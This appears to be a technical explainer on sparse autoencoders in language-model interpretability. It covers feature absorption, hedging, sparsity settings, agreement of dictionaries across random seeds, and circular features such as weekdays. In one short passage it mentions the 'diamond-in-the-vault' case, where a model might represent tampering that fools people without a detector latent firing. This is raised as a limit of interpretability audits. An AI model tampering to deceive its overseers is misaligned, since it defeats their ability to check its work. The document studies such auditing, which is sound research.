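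Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. "Short" implies "starts with S", so "short" is the child feature and "starts with S" is the parent. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent. The table compares the number of active latents when the dictionary keeps the two features separate with the number when the child's latent also carries the parent's direction.

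| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption removes one active latent each time the child occurs, so L0 falls by exactly the child's frequency. The parent latent now fires in 20 of the 25 cases where its feature is present, so its recall drops from 100% to 80%.

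The reconstruction doesn't change at all. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be the directions of the parent and child, at right angles and of length 1, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The two latents have these encoder and decoder directions:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $\mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
| Child | $\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$ |

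If the parent occurs alone, the activation is $\mathbf{p}$, only the parent latent fires, and the reconstruction is $\mathbf{p}$. If both occur, the activation is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The parent latent then fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

The terms in $\delta$ cancel, so the squared error is zero for every degree of absorption. When the child is present, absorption lowers the sum of the activations from 2 to $2-\delta$, so the loss under an L1 penalty is lowest at full absorption.

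In this derivation, the child's decoder direction grows longer than 1. If training fixes its length at 1, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The sum of the activations still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, reaching 1.41 at full absorption, as it did for "blue square". The argument covers only dictionaries of this form and doesn't prove that training will produce them. In the toy model, training did produce full absorption, but when the same features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them.

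Unlike the composition of "blue" and "square" described earlier, absorption needs no extra entry, because the dictionary already has a latent for the child. Adding the parent's direction to that latent also causes no errors, since the child never occurs without the parent.

Real features can vary in strength, and a child feature can sometimes occur without its parent. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on an input where it should have fired at 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67. Absorption also appeared with BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty but limits how many latents can be active across a batch, so leaving one inactive makes room for another that reduces the error.

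*HiPACE* uses the same word for a different outcome. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study cases where a parent such as "fruit" and children such as "apple" and "banana" collapse into one shared direction. Suppose that $k$ children are active together, each active latent costs $\lambda$, and leaving out a child's own latent adds a squared error of $\alpha^2$. Separate latents then cost $k\lambda$, while the shared one costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper if

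$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This matches their formula, which predicted the change on synthetic data to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. Here the specific concepts lose their latents while the general concept's latent keeps firing, so this sense of "absorption" is nearly the opposite of what happened to "short".

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first had to rule out ordinary feature splitting. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L that together detected the letter well. The researchers therefore trained classifiers that could use only $k$ latents, and counted a latent among a letter's main latents if adding it raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08.

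They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which no main latent fired. For each word, they estimated the effect of ablating each of the other latents. They counted the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

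All the dictionaries they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and others they trained on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and showed no clear pattern across layers.

The toy model helps explain the effect of width. A wider dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each can fire on its word in place of the parent latent. If words with their own latents make up 60% of the occurrences of S, full absorption leaves the S latent with a recall of 40%. If they make up all the occurrences, the S latent never fires and may disappear, as in the earlier example of punctuation marks.

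The measured rates are probably too low, because they leave out cases where several latents share the parent's direction and cases where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it writes its answer. However, absorption is especially likely in spelling, since a word's identity always determines its first letter, so the rates for spelling may not apply to concepts with looser connections.

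*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test beyond first letters to families of concepts, and replaces ablation with a calculation. Absorption is complete if all the main latents don't fire and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. The calculation is faster than ablation and works at any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

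### Latents that mix correlated features

Wide dictionaries have more absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that narrow ones have a different fault, which they call feature hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, and the features are correlated, a latent for one feature also picks up part of another.

The simplest case is a dictionary with a single latent. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child whenever the child occurs, and the average squared error is 0.10. If the encoder and decoder share one direction, at an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, the average error is

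$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is smallest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. The best latent therefore contains about 0.3 units of the child for each unit of the parent. It's slightly wrong when the parent occurs alone, but its lower error in the other cases more than makes up for this.

Chanin and colleagues found the same mixing when they trained such autoencoders. If the two features tended not to fire together, the latent picked up a negative component of the second one. A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing for some positively correlated features, but not for features that tended not to fire together or for parent and child features. In the correlated examples where neither feature always implied the other, two latents were enough to recover both features correctly.

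Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and kept training it. For comparison, they trained a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the part that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected for random directions.

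On Gemma-2-2B, they tested dictionaries with between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero at every size. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links. This is good evidence that the old latent had contained part of a related feature. The overall measure is harder to interpret because it shows how far directions move but not how many wrong readings the mixing causes.

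Making a dictionary narrower therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Matryoshka training uses nested dictionaries and involves a similar trade-off because the inner ones are narrow.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that an input contained two on average. The first was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another started training with the correct features but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

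This is a concern for language models because most concepts in text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two subjects are unrelated.

In a larger model with 50 features, 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. The wrong dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error at that L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

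To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, and in the toy model the average was lowest at the correct L0. They also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents also did best near an L0 of about 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse.

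There is strong evidence that a very low L0 damages latents, but weaker evidence that a single value is correct. In the toy models, the true L0 is known because the researchers chose the features. A language model has a true L0 only if a definite set of features is present on each token, which is part of what is in dispute. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers recommend this measure mainly for ruling out bad values. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The first-letter test worked best at an L0 between 25 and 100, well below 200. The two experiments used different dictionaries and tasks, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the best L0 depends on the concept.

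### Testing a latent in practice

Someone who wants to rely on a latent can adapt the first-letter test to another concept. The first step is to build a labelled test set that includes many subtypes of the concept, because absorption often affects whole subtypes and a random sample can miss them. If a latent fails to fire on one city that accounts for 0.1% of mentions of American cities, a random sample of 300 mentions has a 74% chance of not including that city. It's better to list the cities and test several passages for each.

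Next, the researcher trains a linear probe on separate examples to check that the activations contain information about the concept. The researcher then finds the main latents, adding more as long as each clearly improves the F1 score, and measures their precision and recall for each subtype. Suppose the probe finds 950 of the 1,000 positive cases in the test set. If the main latents fire on 700 of those 950, the researcher inspects the 250 they miss.

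For each miss, the researcher looks for the latent that took over. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the probe has direction $\mathbf{w}$, the latent's share of the activation's component along the probe is

$$\frac{f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{w})}{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}}$$

If a single latent supplies at least 40% in 180 of the 250 misses, the estimated absorption rate is 180/950, or 19%. You can often tell what happened from the latent's label, as with "short". Ablating the latent, with and without its component along the probe, then tests whether the model uses the information. In the remaining 70 cases, several latents may share the direction, or the dictionary may have failed to reconstruct it.

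This procedure needs labelled examples of every subtype that matters. In the diamond-in-the-vault case, nobody can supply labelled examples of tampering that fools people. A "tampering" latent could have perfect recall on every known method of tampering and still not fire on a new one that the model represents, because another latent carries the information.

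## Comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds

A latent can fire wherever its concept is present and still be the result of chance in one training run. An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by the random seed. To find out how much the learned dictionary depends on the seed, researchers train the autoencoder again with a new seed and keep the activations, the dictionary size and all other settings the same. Any difference between the two dictionaries then comes from the training procedure, because the language model hasn't changed.

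### Matching two unordered lists

Latents have no inherent order. Shuffling them, along with their encoder and decoder directions, produces an autoencoder that computes exactly the same thing, so latent 17 in one dictionary has no special connection to latent 17 in another. A comparison therefore starts by pairing latents with similar directions. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities between their decoder directions:

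| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The simplest method, maximum cosine, pairs each latent in A with the closest one in B. This gives cosine similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.77. Two of the three latents have a counterpart above the usual cutoff of 0.7, but A1 and A2 have the same counterpart. Starting from B instead gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, which average 0.67, and only one latent has a counterpart above the cutoff.

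A one-to-one matching uses every latent exactly once. Of the six possible matchings, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.80. A3 is closer to B2 than to B3, but pairing A3 with B2 would leave A2 with B3 and lower the total to 1.60. The average is now 0.60, and only A1 has a counterpart above the cutoff.

With $n$ latents there are $n!$ possible matchings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, but the number of steps grows as $n^3$, so it's still slow for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, an AI research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match 131,072 latents.

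Researchers then report an average or a count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average maximum cosine, the share of latents whose maximum cosine is above 0.7, and a stricter count that also uses the encoder directions.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025) give the stricter count in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7.

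The cutoff has some basis in the data. The matched cosines form two groups, close pairs and poor ones, and EleutherAI reported that 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. The cutoff is also far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction has an absolute cosine of only about 0.15. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so latents counted as shared need not be identical.

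Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth-layer feedforward network in Pythia 160M, a small open model. The training data was the same eight billion tokens, in the same order, for every seed. Autoencoders trained from two different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. EleutherAI's earlier write-up of what appears to be the same experiment gave 53%, so the figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. For the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

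With nine runs instead of two, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from each new run, only about 1% would have no counterpart after eight comparisons, so some latents must reappear easily and others hardly ever. Paulo and Belrose also found that a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in unmatched latents better than one that falls to zero.

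Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as they added latents to the dictionary or let more latents fire at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Feature absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They point out that absorption becomes more common with longer training and at lower L0, but seeds disagree less in both cases.

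Unshared latents had lower detection scores on average, but many had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside words. Another fired on definite articles and similar words in legal language. It had a detection score of 0.91 and a cosine similarity of 0.27 with its counterpart. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their high scores, so the examples show only that a latent with a good explanation may not reappear in another dictionary.

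"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. It also warns that dictionaries may agree because they started from the same seed. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in two of those dictionaries are weaker evidence for a unique list than similar latents from independent runs.

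### Estimating how often a latent reappears

Comparing two runs gives each latent a yes or a no. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used enough runs to estimate a probability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 used the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one dictionary as the anchor and compared it with the other $N = 95$. For a latent with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

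$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right\}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ are the directions in the $k$th other dictionary. The expression in braces counts as 1 if that dictionary has a close enough latent and as 0 if it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent reappears at least 91 times and an unstable one at most 4 times.

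By this measure, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. The average probability was about 0.75. Replacing maximum cosine with a one-to-one matching hardly changed which latents had a match.

The unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off and was still near 8% after ten billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. The shares also varied between models and layers. In a wider comparison using dictionaries of the same size, the unstable share in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B it was below 5% in every dictionary tested. One Pythia 160M dictionary with 65,536 latents reached 47%.

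The type of autoencoder also made a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| Type | Latents active | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
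| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels. HierarchicalTopK and ReLU dictionaries are more stable than TopK ones, but they reconstruct less accurately at similar sparsity. JumpReLU with 93 active latents is as accurate as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. All of these dictionaries were trained on the same layer of the same model, so much of the instability depends on the choice of autoencoder.

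As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of cutoffs, although automatic labels for the random network's latents could still score well. The stable latents in the trained model therefore reflect structure that GPT-2 learned in training.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to the letters "Tor" at the start of a word or to words containing "cran", while typical stable ones responded to phrases like "so as to" or to reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. After seeing labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 other latents as stable or unstable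 from their explanations alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by removing randomly chosen ones from the reconstructions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in how often the two kinds fire. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the variance explained and raised GPT-2's prediction loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable latents reduced the variance explained and raised the loss much more.

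These averages over all tokens show that unstable latents account for little of what the dictionary as a whole captures. But a latent that matters a lot for one rare fact would hardly affect the averages, so an auditor can't conclude from them that every unstable latent is safe to ignore.

The researchers also built a dictionary mostly from recurring latents. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates with the same cutoff of 0.7, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief training on about two million tokens, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. On a standard benchmark, it was slightly better at finding concepts with a single latent (0.673 versus 0.656) and at automatic interpretation (0.850 versus 0.818). It was slightly worse on two other tests. A dictionary made from the least reproducible latents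 did worse than one trained from random weights for equally long.

Further training of the pooled dictionary shifted some latents towards directions with a lower reappearance probability. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction and aren't just noise. The method requires several full training runs, and it doesn't show that a single run could be as stable without losing accuracy.

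### The argument that agreement is attainable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the conclusion that inconsistent features are something researchers must accept. They argue that agreement between runs is attainable and should be a research priority, because the effort of labelling latents and tracing how they interact is partly wasted if the latents disappear in the next run. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents each, with directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$, it is

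$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{b}_j\|}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The score for the three-by-three table above is 0.60. PW-MCC has no cutoff, so a pair with a cosine of 0.69 contributes almost as much as one with 0.71. It also ignores sign, so opposite directions count as a perfect match.

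Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. These are some of the scores:

| Type | Pythia 160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

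A gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. For each type of autoencoder, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The scores therefore reflect tuning for agreement and are probably higher than typical values.

Matched latents with higher cosine similarity had more similar explanations. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Agreement was also lower for latents that were active less often, so a single run is least reliable for things like rare facts. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

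One of their synthetic experiments shows that two runs can disagree even when both recover the true features closely. The data had 80 true features, and the dictionaries had 160 latents. The average cosine similarity between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. A dictionary with spare latents can approximate one feature in several ways, and different runs learn different spare latents.

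The opposite experiment, with too few latents, is less informative. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average cosine similarity was 0.74 with the true features and 0.62 between runs. But the activations had only 20 dimensions, where a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 random directions and about 0.56 with the closest of 80. Much of the apparent recovery could be chance, which is a good reason to report such scores next to a random baseline.

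Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that the latents are correct. In the earlier experiments on low L0 and on absorption, the faults arose because the wrong latents had a lower loss, so a new seed could easily reproduce them. Song and colleagues say in the published version of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), that consistent dictionaries can still lead to plausible but unfaithful explanations. They recommend reporting PW-MCC whenever researchers design autoencoders or release them for others to use. They accept that the money in a one-off study may be better spent on longer training, but they would treat the lack of a comparison between seeds as a limitation.

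### Why the headline numbers differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities:

| Study | TopK dictionary | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 latents, Pythia 160M | Latents shared by two runs, strict test | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | Latents with a counterpart in another run, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The same | Latents that recur in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
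| Song and colleagues | 16,384 latents, Pythia 160M | Average cosine of matched latents | 0.82 |

The 42% is most comparable to the 75%, because both describe a comparison between two runs. The 52% uses a stricter criterion, recurrence across nearly all runs. The 0.82 is an average cosine, not a percentage of latents. In the three-by-three example, the average cosine was 0.60 even though only one latent in three was shared.

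The choice of metric doesn't explain the whole difference, however. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which would be surprising if only 42% of latents had close counterparts. The one-to-one requirement doesn't matter much either. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with and without it, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The additional test on the encoder directions probably lowers the 42% somewhat, as would a stricter cutoff. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the cutoff reduced the stable share for every type of autoencoder but didn't change how the types ranked.

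The studies also used different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose used twice as many latents as the other two groups did for their small models, and they found that a larger dictionary lowers agreement. But Gerasimov and colleagues saw no general effect of size. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5% in layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia. The dictionaries also differed in sparsity. Song and colleagues' best TopK setting for Pythia had only 20 active latents, and both other groups found more agreement when fewer latents could fire. Finally, Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward network, while the others used the residual stream.

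Training length can't account for the low figure, because Paulo and Belrose trained on eight billion tokens, far more than the others, and longer training increases agreement. In other studies, though, a researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may overestimate how much of the disagreement between seeds is permanent. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited computing power, the error can seem to have settled before the decoder directions agree.

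The studies' results also differ on which autoencoders are stable. ReLU with an L1 penalty had the fewest unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison but the lowest PW-MCC in Song and colleagues'. Dead latents, which almost never fire, are a likely reason. A dead latent gets little training, so its direction is unlikely to match any in another run, but it still counts in the PW-MCC average. A dictionary in which 40% of latents match at 0.95 and the other 60% match at 0.15, which is chance level, would score 0.47. Song and colleagues found many rarely active latents in their ReLU dictionaries, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used an additional loss to revive dead ones. Neither study tested whether this explains the whole reversal.

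### Missing content or different axes

When a latent has no counterpart in the other dictionary, that dictionary may have missed the content, or it may represent the same content with a different set of latents. Cosine similarity between individual latents can't distinguish these cases.

In three dimensions, for example, dictionary A could have latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B could have latents along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Every latent in A has cosine similarities of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 with those in B, so at a cutoff of 0.7 no latent in A matches any in B. But both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation (1, 1, 0) exactly, using the code (1, 1, 0) in A and (1⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in B.

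Sparsity would normally favour A, because its code uses two latents and B's uses three. This advantage can disappear when many features share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with synthetic 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of 8 features out of 100. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the other twenty had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance. A few directions are enough to describe everything in a plane, and many choices of directions work about equally well.

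Real unstable latents show a milder version of this pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, the directions of unstable latents effectively use about 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as their own. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their direction in one dictionary worked nearly as well on another.

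This is good evidence that unstable latents come from a region of the space that different runs share. It is weaker evidence that each one is a rotated version of something in the other dictionaries, because 450 dimensions can hold a lot of content that one run could include and another leave out. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Concepts that vary continuously, such as dates, are another possible source of arbitrary axes.

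*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched latents from different autoencoder seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. The degree to which causal effects were concentrated in a few latents was stable across seeds of the physics networks themselves, but this doesn't show that two dictionaries for the same network would attribute an effect to the same content.

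To test whether another dictionary captures what a particular latent represents, researchers can look at its reconstruction error on the passages where the latent fires. This is more informative than checking whether some combination of the other dictionary's directions can produce the latent's direction, which is nearly always possible with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. If the error is unusually high, as the smallest GPT-2 dictionary's was on "make sure", the dictionary is probably missing something. If the error is normal, researchers can train a linear probe for the concept on the real activations and apply it to the other dictionary's reconstructions. If the probe still works, the information is present under different latents. The information in the latent for Supreme Court citations could be either missing from the other dictionary or present under different latents, since a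 cosine of 0.10 with its assigned counterpart is compatible with both.

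## Concepts that vary continuously

Concepts such as temperature, color and time of year vary continuously, so they have no natural division into separate latents. A model may represent such a concept as a curve or surface in activation space, where nearby points stand for similar values. Researchers call this shape a feature manifold. A dictionary has to approximate it with a limited number of directions, and the training loss may not determine which ones.

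### Weekdays on a circle

The days of the week were the first clear case in a language model. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked which features need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible in either of two cases. In the first, its two coordinates are statistically independent after some rotation and shift, as might be true of latitude and longitude. In the second, the feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Dog breeds that each have their own direction might be an example. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

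Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle, with the days of the week in order around it. Two other groups gave similar circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The strength of the feature varied along another dimension, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

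They then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

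### Dividing a circle

Suppose a concept's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and only one latent can fire at a time. For a value at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest decoder direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the error is largest for a value halfway between two of them, where the squared error is $\sin^2(180°/n)$.

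| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 51.4° | 0.188 | 0.064 |
| 14 | 25.7° | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 28 | 12.9° | 0.013 | 0.004 |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero, so a larger dictionary can keep splitting the circle without ever reaching atomic pieces. If two latents can fire together, neighbouring ones reconstruct every value exactly. An L1 penalty still slightly favours splitting, because a value halfway between two directions needs activations that sum to 1.11 with 7 latents, 1.03 with 14 and 1.01 with 28.

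Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so where the divisions fall can depend on the random seed. If twelve latents cover the time of year, they might be centred on the middle of each month in one run and on the boundaries between months in another. A latent labelled "June" in the first dictionary would then overlap with one for late June and early July in the second.

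A comparison between seeds could easily miss this. The two sets of directions are only 15 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.97, so all twelve latents would count as shared at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Any two evenly spaced sets of four or more directions in one plane would also pass this cutoff. Latents can therefore match across runs and still represent different stretches of a continuous concept.

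The argument depends on the values filling the circle. If the model uses only seven points, one for each weekday, seven latents aligned with them have no error, so an eighth would not reduce the error further. Rotating the seven latents by half the angle between neighbouring days would give an error of 0.188 on every day, so the correct division would have a lower loss.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

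Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but disputed what it means. Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved weekdays by similar amounts to clock times.

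They also changed the activation directly in prompts that required the model to predict an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted hour by only slightly more than a minute. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the time of day mainly outside the circle.

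Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between weekdays either. The words before a weekday shifted its activation considerably, but in much the same way for all seven days. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained. This is good evidence that, at least in this model, seven latents are the natural division for weekdays despite their circular arrangement. Gupta and colleagues didn't test continuous concepts such as colour.

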